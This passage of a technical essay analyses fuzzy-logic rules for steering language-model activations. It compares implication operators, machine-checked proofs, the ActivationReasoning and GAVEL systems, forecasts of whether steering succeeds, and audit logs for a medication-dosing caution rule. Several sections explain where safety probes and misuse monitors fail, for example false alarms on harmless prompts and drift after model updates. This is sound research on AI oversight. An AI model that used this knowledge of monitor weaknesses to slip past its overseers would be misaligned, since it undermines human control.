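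The balance point also depends on the implication. Under Reichenbach, the pushes cancel at c = a/(a + b), so readings of a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 give c = 0.75, closer to what the dosing rule requires. Under Gödel, once both rules are broken, their violations are 1 − c and c, regardless of the probe readings.

Logic alone can't determine whether clinicians should get warnings. The operator can decide this by writing the exception into the condition, as in "if the text concerns doses and the user is not a clinician, express caution". With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this condition has degree 0.7 under the minimum, 0.63 under the product and 0.6 under Łukasiewicz. I think writing in the exception is usually better than keeping two conflicting rules, because a reader can see which one takes priority.

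Rules that agree can cause a smaller problem. If two rules each require caution of 0.6, that level satisfies both, but a system that adds their violations pushes toward it twice as hard as it would for one rule.

### Do logical truths stay true?

A tautology is a formula that is true whatever its parts are, such as "if A, then A". Under fuzzy operators it may be only partly true. Medina Grespan and colleagues proposed measuring the loss by averaging a tautology's truth degree over all possible inputs, with every value from 0 to 1 counting equally. For "if A, then A" under Reichenbach, the truth degree is 1 − a + a², and its average is

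∫₀¹ (1 − a + a²) da = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

They call this average the tautology's consistency. Under Kleene-Dienes it is 0.75, and under any R-implication it is 1.

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues reported averages over ten tautologies for three sets of operators. The Gödel average was by far the lowest because they define the Gödel implication as fully true only when a < c, whereas the standard condition is a ≤ c. Under their definition, "if A, then A" is only as true as A instead of fully true, and most of the ten tautologies compare two equal values. The table's last column applies the standard definition to the same ten formulas, using each implication's own t-norm and 1 − x for "not".

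| Operators | Published average | Average with a ≤ c |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Goguen | not included | 0.86 |
| Reichenbach | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Kleene-Dienes | not included | 0.75 |

So Gödel goes from last place to first. It falls short only on "A or not A" and "not both A and not A", which average 0.75. Łukasiewicz makes both fully true but falls short on formulas that use a statement twice, such as "if A or A, then A", because of the same double counting that affects overlapping probes.

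The law against contradictions, "not both A and not A", also matters when rules conflict. "Cautious and not cautious" can be partly true under the minimum and the product, but it is always completely false under Łukasiewicz. If one rule requires caution and another requires its absence, both at full strength, only under Łukasiewicz is the pair completely unsatisfiable at every level of caution.

These averages are a rough guide at best, because they depend on which tautologies one picks and give a reading of 0.5 as much weight as a reading of 0.99. If most probe readings are close to 0 or 1, Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes will keep tautologies nearly true because they are continuous. Gödel and Goguen can still fail when readings are close to 0. At a reading of 0.01, Goguen makes "A is equivalent to A and A" true only to degree 0.01. A high score can also have an uninteresting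 cause. Medina Grespan and colleagues prove that under the product conjunction and Reichenbach implication, the consistency of "this conjunction is equivalent to itself" approaches 1 as the conjunction gets longer. This happens because a long product is nearly always close to 0, and a false statement implies anything.

### Consistency and learning

Łukasiewicz's consistency did not make it the best choice for training networks in experiments by Medina Grespan and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise digits and to work out the last digit of the sum or product of two digits. The networks had no labels for the arithmetic, only rules linking it to the recognised digits. With 1,000 labelled digits, average accuracy on the arithmetic was 88.0% with Goguen, 87.3% with Kleene-Dienes, 76.9% with Reichenbach and 75.9% with Łukasiewicz.

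Kleene-Dienes, the least consistent of the four, came second, but it needed initial training with Goguen. Łukasiewicz came last even after the researchers replaced its "and" with a plain sum. The original "and" joined every labelled example and rule into one statement, whose value and gradient are both 0 until the network is nearly right about everything. Goguen also did best at marking phrases in sentences. But in van Krieken and colleagues' digit experiments, it had made networks worse than using no rules, so this ranking isn't reliable for learning either.

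In a poster about their training experiments, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) conclude that operators with good theoretical properties aren't necessarily the best in practice. They designed their later smooth logic, which did well in the dice experiment, to put good gradients ahead of logical soundness.

The tension matters much less when a system steers by violation or to the required level, because neither method uses gradients. Such a system can use Łukasiewicz for its logical properties without its drawbacks in training. But the value of a long "and" is still 0 for most inputs, whichever steering method the system uses.

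### What proof assistants have checked

Proofs about these operators involve many similar cases, which makes mistakes easy. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, therefore wrote them in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They found errors in earlier work, including their own incorrect assumption that one fuzzy logic was sound because similar ones were.

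The table gives their results for "and", "or" and "not". "Sound" means that a formula with degree 1 is true in ordinary logic and a formula with degree 0 is false. "Idempotent" means that "A and A" has the same degree as A. Shadow-lifting is the earlier requirement that making one part of an "and" truer makes the whole truer. They test it where all parts have equal, non-zero degrees.

| Logic | Sound | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
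|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | no |
| Product | yes | no | yes | yes |

For example, their scale for comparing numbers gives "1 = 2" a degree of 2/3, because the numbers are fairly close. The Łukasiewicz "or" then gives "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" a degree of min(1, 2/3 + 2/3) = 1, so a false statement comes out wholly true. In a steering rule, "the text concerns doses or drug interactions" would likewise be wholly true if both readings were 0.5, so weak signals joined by "or" can trigger the rule at full strength.

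No logic in the table has all the properties, partly because no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once, as Varnai and Dimarogonas proved. The reason is easiest to see under a slightly stronger requirement than shadow-lifting, that making either part truer always makes the whole truer. Idempotence and associativity make "A and (A and B)" equal to "A and B". Under the stronger requirement, two second parts that give the same result with A must be equal, so "A and B" equals B. A then makes no difference, which breaks the requirement. A steering condition therefore has to either ignore duplicate probes, as the minimum does, or let every probe count, as the product does.

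The 2024 work left out implication. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) adds it in Rocq, the new name for Coq. The paper confirms that residuation, which the transitivity argument relies on, holds for the Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz implications, each with its own t-norm. It also confirms that applying the Łukasiewicz negation, 1 − x, twice restores the original degree, while applying the negation derived from Gödel or Goguen implication twice does not.

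The paper then proves that a set of inference rules for each of these three logics never leads from valid premises to an invalid conclusion. This holds even for Łukasiewicz logic, though it isn't sound in the 2024 sense. Its rules guarantee inequalities between truth degrees, not that a formula with degree 1 is true in ordinary logic.

The researchers report that residuation doesn't always hold for some S-implications, such as Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes, and the failed chain from doses to caution is an example. An operator who chains rules under either implication has to calculate each required level directly or add up the violations. The machine-checked proofs cover only the formulas, so a system can apply verified logic correctly to a wrong dose reading.

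## Can steering by rules be predicted and audited?

An operator who deploys the dosing rule will want to predict what the system will do with new text and explain what it did with earlier text. Steering is predictable if the rule and the readings determine the push, and the push keeps the behaviour within known limits. It is auditable if a third party can work out from a log why a push occurred.

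Steering can be auditable without being predictable, and the reverse is also possible. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues use the current error and its moving average to set the probability of steering each token, and a random draw then decides whether to steer it. At a probability of 0.3, two runs with identical readings can differ, so nobody can predict whether a given token will be steered. Their stability proof doesn't help with this, because it covers the average error and its spread rather than any single answer. But an auditor can explain every steering decision if the log keeps the moving average and the result of each draw. A hard cut-off on a reading that nobody records is easy to predict, but its decisions are impossible to explain afterwards.

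All five implications meet the first half of the predictability test because each returns exactly one number for a given a, c, rule weight r and conversion. Near a jump, however, a tiny error in a reading can change that number a lot. It is much harder to determine whether the push keeps the behaviour within limits.

### Rules that steer towards their conclusions

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, describe a system in which logical rules over activations decide where to steer. It starts from a dictionary of concepts, each with a name, a representation and a threshold. The representation can be a single autoencoder feature, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree over features. To find features for "bridge", the system compares tokens that carry the label "bridge" with tokens that don't, and picks the features whose average activation rises most. The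 threshold τ is the value that maximises balanced accuracy on the labelled tokens:

½(TPR(τ) + TNR(τ))

TPR is the share of "bridge" tokens that score τ or more, and TNR is the share of other tokens that score below τ. The two shares are weighted equally however rare the concept is, which could be a problem for a dosing rule. If both are 0.9 and 5% of texts concern doses, the concept activates correctly for 45 of every 1,000 texts and wrongly for 95.

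When the model reads a text, the system subtracts τ from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero. Any concept with something left over counts as true, so 0.9 for "bridge" becomes plain "bridge". A rule engine then does forward chaining. It applies every rule whose condition holds, adds the conclusions to the list of true statements, and repeats until nothing new appears. From "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge", even if no feature stands for that bridge. Finally, the system steers towards a conclusion. With a single decoder direction d, the steering equation is

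h ← h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

so α = 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as the activation vector itself.

The degrees are reduced to 0 or 1 before the rules run, and α doesn't depend on the degrees. Helff and colleagues set α separately for each task and model. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.4 on one task and 10 on another. The system therefore supports applying explicit rules to activations, but not any fuzzy implication, since all five give the same result when every input is 0 or 1.

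The main test, PrOntoQA, consists of puzzles about invented creatures. In one, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. Alex is a lempus, so the statement that Alex is not fast is true, but proving it takes five steps. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
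| Base model, rules in English | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Instruction-tuned model, rules in English | 71.0% | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model, rules in structured form | 49.3% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Base model with ActivationReasoning | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison is uneven because ActivationReasoning receives the rules in symbolic form and has a rule engine to chain them, while the other versions have to do the chaining themselves. The engine chains rules as reliably over five steps as over one. The notation alone doesn't help, since the model stayed near chance when it received the same structured rules as text (third row). So the rule engine probably accounts for most of the gain, and the remaining 5% of errors presumably come from detecting concepts or from steering.

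Accuracy depends heavily on steering strength, even when the logic stays the same. With Gemma 2 9B and one-step puzzles, accuracy was 33% at α = 0.2, 76% at 0.3, 94% at 0.4, 78% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.6. Scores that far below 50% on true-or-false questions suggest that the model often gave neither answer. Someone who knew all the rules and readings could have predicted the system's inferences but not the model's output.

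A second task separates the two even more clearly. The model reads a description of a train's colours and names the country with the matching flag. When the descriptions stated the colours outright, the system detected all of them in both Llama and Gemma and used the same rules, but Llama named the right country 75% of the time and Gemma 94%. For Egypt, the system reduced Llama's accuracy from 100% to 35%, while Gemma was always right with it. There were only about 20 descriptions per country, but the difference probably arose in the steering, since the readings and rules were equally good for both models.

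Helff and colleagues also tested detection alone, on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful content in 14 categories. Each rule has one step, such as "terrorism → unsafe", and the test checks whether "unsafe" comes out true. Balanced accuracy was 57.9% for plain autoencoder features, 73.4% for ActivationReasoning with a single feature per concept, and 83.0% for ActivationReasoning with decision trees. The last two used the same simple rules, so the difference between them comes from better concept readings. For misinformation, even the decision trees reached only 62.0%, not far above chance.

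### Rules that a person can edit

GAVEL, the Boolean rule system of Rozenfeld and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 23 cognitive elements, including tasks such as "create content" and topics such as "taxation". To build the detector, the researchers collect short example sentences for each element, ask the model to think about the element while revising them, and record the activations. A small recurrent network, trained on about 300 examples per element, then outputs each element's probability as the text goes on.

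The rules are short. For example, "threaten and taxation" detects a scammer posing as a tax authority, and "create content and electoral politics" detects election propaganda. The election rule would also cover a neutral voting guide. An operator who wants to allow such guides could add "and conspiratorial", which is already in the vocabulary, without any retraining. Using an element outside the vocabulary, such as "medication doses", requires new examples and a newly trained detector.

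Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects for each kind. The average AUC (the chance that a misuse conversation scores higher than a harmless one) was 0.99. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.96, and the false-alarm rate was at most 2% in every category. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

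GAVEL's rules were better than the direct classifier at separating misuse from its near neighbours, but they flagged more ordinary conversations. In one public dataset they flagged 8.8% of chats, while the classifier flagged 3%. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made detection easier than it would be with real users.

Another limit is that the experiments usually counted an element as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. A joking threat at the start and a question about tax returns much later would together satisfy the tax-scam rule. GAVEL marks the tokens that triggered each element, so an auditor could spot this mistake quickly. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider the restriction to Boolean rules a strength because high-stakes uses need an exact definition of a violation.

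### Forecasting whether a push will work

The steering strength alone doesn't determine the outcome, so a forecast would help. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts at many different strengths. One of the concepts, "response contains an explicit warning", is close to the caution in the dosing rule. Another language model classified each of the 1.4 million answers as missing the concept, successfully steered, or no longer addressing the prompt coherently. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were successes, depending on the model and the steering method. The range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

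They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of an answer. The classifier compares the hidden states (the activations at each layer) with and without steering, and relies mostly on the first two tokens. Its macro-F1 was about 0.7 on concepts it hadn't seen in training, and about 0.8 on concepts it had seen when they were steered with a difference of means. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, and weights the three classes equally.

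The classifier caught 87% to 93% of the incoherent answers, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as having too little steering. In a dosing system, it would be useful for detecting when text is about to become incoherent, but it would not reliably predict whether steering will produce the warning.

Fan and colleagues also used the classifier to choose the steering strength. The classifier ranked candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the system generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping when one worked. This succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength and generated 11% as many tokens. But because α then comes from the classifier, an auditor can't recompute it from a, c and r, and the log would also have to include the classifier's predictions.

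An operator can also screen steering vectors before using them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how strongly a vector favours the target word when converted directly into next-token scores. Across five models, this measure's rank correlation with steering success over concepts was 0.86 to 0.91. Caution has no single target word, so the measure may work less well for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks at the examples used to build the vector. Over 36 datasets, steering worked better and moved fewer answers the wrong way when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found that similar measures of separation predict steerability across model families, even after controlling for the main confounders. These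 measures can help an operator reject a bad caution vector, but they don't predict a particular answer.

Known limits on behaviour also have to include side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the strength and layer that most increase the target behaviour while keeping damage to other abilities within a set limit. Both effects can vary sharply with strength and layer, so the paper describes a vector by the frontier of best trade-offs between them rather than by a single control setting. The dosing rule therefore needs a cap on α for each vector and layer, set by testing. Even below the cap, the limits hold for the average answer, not for every answer.

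### Boolean and graded logs

A Boolean log entry might read "doses: present; caution: absent; steered at strength 4". Almost anyone can understand such entries, and they are easy to count, but checking a graded entry takes some arithmetic.

Suppose a reader is harmed after a blunt answer about doses, and the dose reading was 0.48 with a cut-off of 0.5. A Boolean log would record "doses: absent", as it would for a gardening text with a reading of 0.02. A graded log would record the 0.48. After a month of such entries, the operator could see how many dosing texts fall just short of the cut-off and what lowering it to 0.45 would do.

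A system can keep graded records even if its rules are Boolean, and this is probably the best arrangement for decisions such as refusals. But it has to store the right scores. ActivationReasoning sets every score below the threshold to zero before it builds its table of concepts, so a log of that table would omit scores that fell just short of the threshold. GAVEL's soft score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the elements a rule requires, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. A t-norm never returns more than its smallest input, which here is 0.4. An auditor therefore shouldn't read the soft score as the truth degree of the rule's condition, though it may be fine for ranking alarms.

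Boolean entries can also leave out the order of concepts, not just their degrees. In the flag task, "blue and white and red" leads to France and "red and white and blue" leads to the Netherlands. These conditions are logically identical, because order doesn't matter to "and". Gemma still got nearly all the cases right for both countries, so the system must use the order of the colours somewhere outside the written rules. A log with only the rules and the true concepts wouldn't show why the system chose France.

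### A sample entry for the dosing rule

The log for a graded rule has to record both readings, the rule weight, the implication, the conversion and the resulting strength. Here is an entry for a text that is strongly about doses and shows almost no caution.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | If the text concerns medication doses, express caution |
| Dose reading (a) | 0.800 |
| Caution reading (c) | 0.100 |
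| Rule weight (r) | 0.900 |
| Implication | Łukasiewicz |
| Conversion | Steer to the required level |
| Required level | 0.700 |
| Steering strength (α) | 6.09 |

An auditor can check this with a calculator. The rule's truth degree is 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is below 0.9, so the system had a reason to push. The required level is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. With a caution probe of length ‖w‖ = 0.5, the strength is

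α = (logit(0.7) − logit(0.1)) / 0.5 = (0.847 + 2.197) / 0.5 = 6.09

The probe's length, the layers, the cap on α, and the versions of the model, probes and steering vector rarely change, so the log can store them once and refer to them by a version number. Each entry also needs the smoothed value if the system smooths its readings, and the previous state if it has separate on and off thresholds.

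Leaving out any of the main fields makes the entry ambiguous. Without the conversion, 0.7 could be a target for caution or a violation, because a − c is also 0.7. Without the implication, the auditor would have to guess it from α, which would be 7.17 under Gödel, 6.28 under Goguen, 8.29 under Reichenbach and 8.79 under Kleene-Dienes. Guessing it this way works only if the log stores the readings precisely. If the log rounded them to 0.8 and 0.1, the Łukasiewicz strength could be anywhere from 4.7 to 8.1, a range that includes the Gödel and Goguen values.

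The log also needs entries for texts that got no push. Without an entry for the travel article that mentions aspirin, for example, an auditor couldn't tell whether the answer already met the required level or the system never checked the rule. Storing an entry for every rule at every token could take a lot of space, so an operator might keep the entries for all pushes and near misses, plus a random sample of the rest.

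None of these fields shows whether the steering worked. The log also needs a caution score for the finished answer from a judge that doesn't use the caution probe. A high score doesn't prove that the steering caused the caution, since the model might have been cautious anyway. The operator can check this by running a sample of the same prompts again without steering.

### Clear rules over unreliable readings

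The most serious objection to auditing by rules is that the arithmetic in the sample entry is correct whatever the 0.800 measures. If the concept reading is unreliable, a clear rule only makes the system look transparent, and a tidy log may lead people to trust it more than they should.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models, using pairs such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. On a separate set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, the probes flagged 29% to 42%. A log entry for one of the flagged prompts would show a harmful request, a rule against harmful requests and a refusal, which are consistent with each other even though the prompt was harmless. A dosing probe could fail in the same way on a recipe with quantities in milligrams.

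*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) points out that a direction can score well in training by encoding something that merely correlates with the concept, then degrade when that correlation weakens. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, which are common in real use. Adding a rule engine doesn't fix these problems. *CPUNeSy* (2026) notes that systems that pair a language model with a logical solver inherit the solver's correctness, but their only check on a badly supported premise is whether the solver can still run.

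A log of readings and rules is only part of an audit. The other part is checking the readings against the text. Explicit rules make this possible because they separate a claim such as "this text concerns doses" from the decision about what to do, so a person can compare the claim with the text. If a single network turned activations directly into a steering strength, there would be no such claim to check.

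People can check this by reading a random sample of the texts that received a push. If 60 of 200 don't concern doses, the false share is 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. They would also need to read a sample of texts that received no push, to look for doses that the probe missed.

They should repeat the check after every model update. Tsatsos found that probes kept nearly the same AUC when applied unchanged to later versions of a model, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This suggests that a yes-or-no detector could keep working after an update if the operator resets its cut-off, but a fuzzy implication also depends on the values of the readings. If an update lowered every 0.8 to 0.6 without changing the order of the readings, the AUC would stay the same, but the Łukasiewicz rule would require 0.2 less caution.

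The log could show the results of these checks next to the relevant readings. An auditor would learn much more from "Dose reading 0.800; 52 of the last 80 sampled texts with similar readings were about doses" than from the 0.800 alone.
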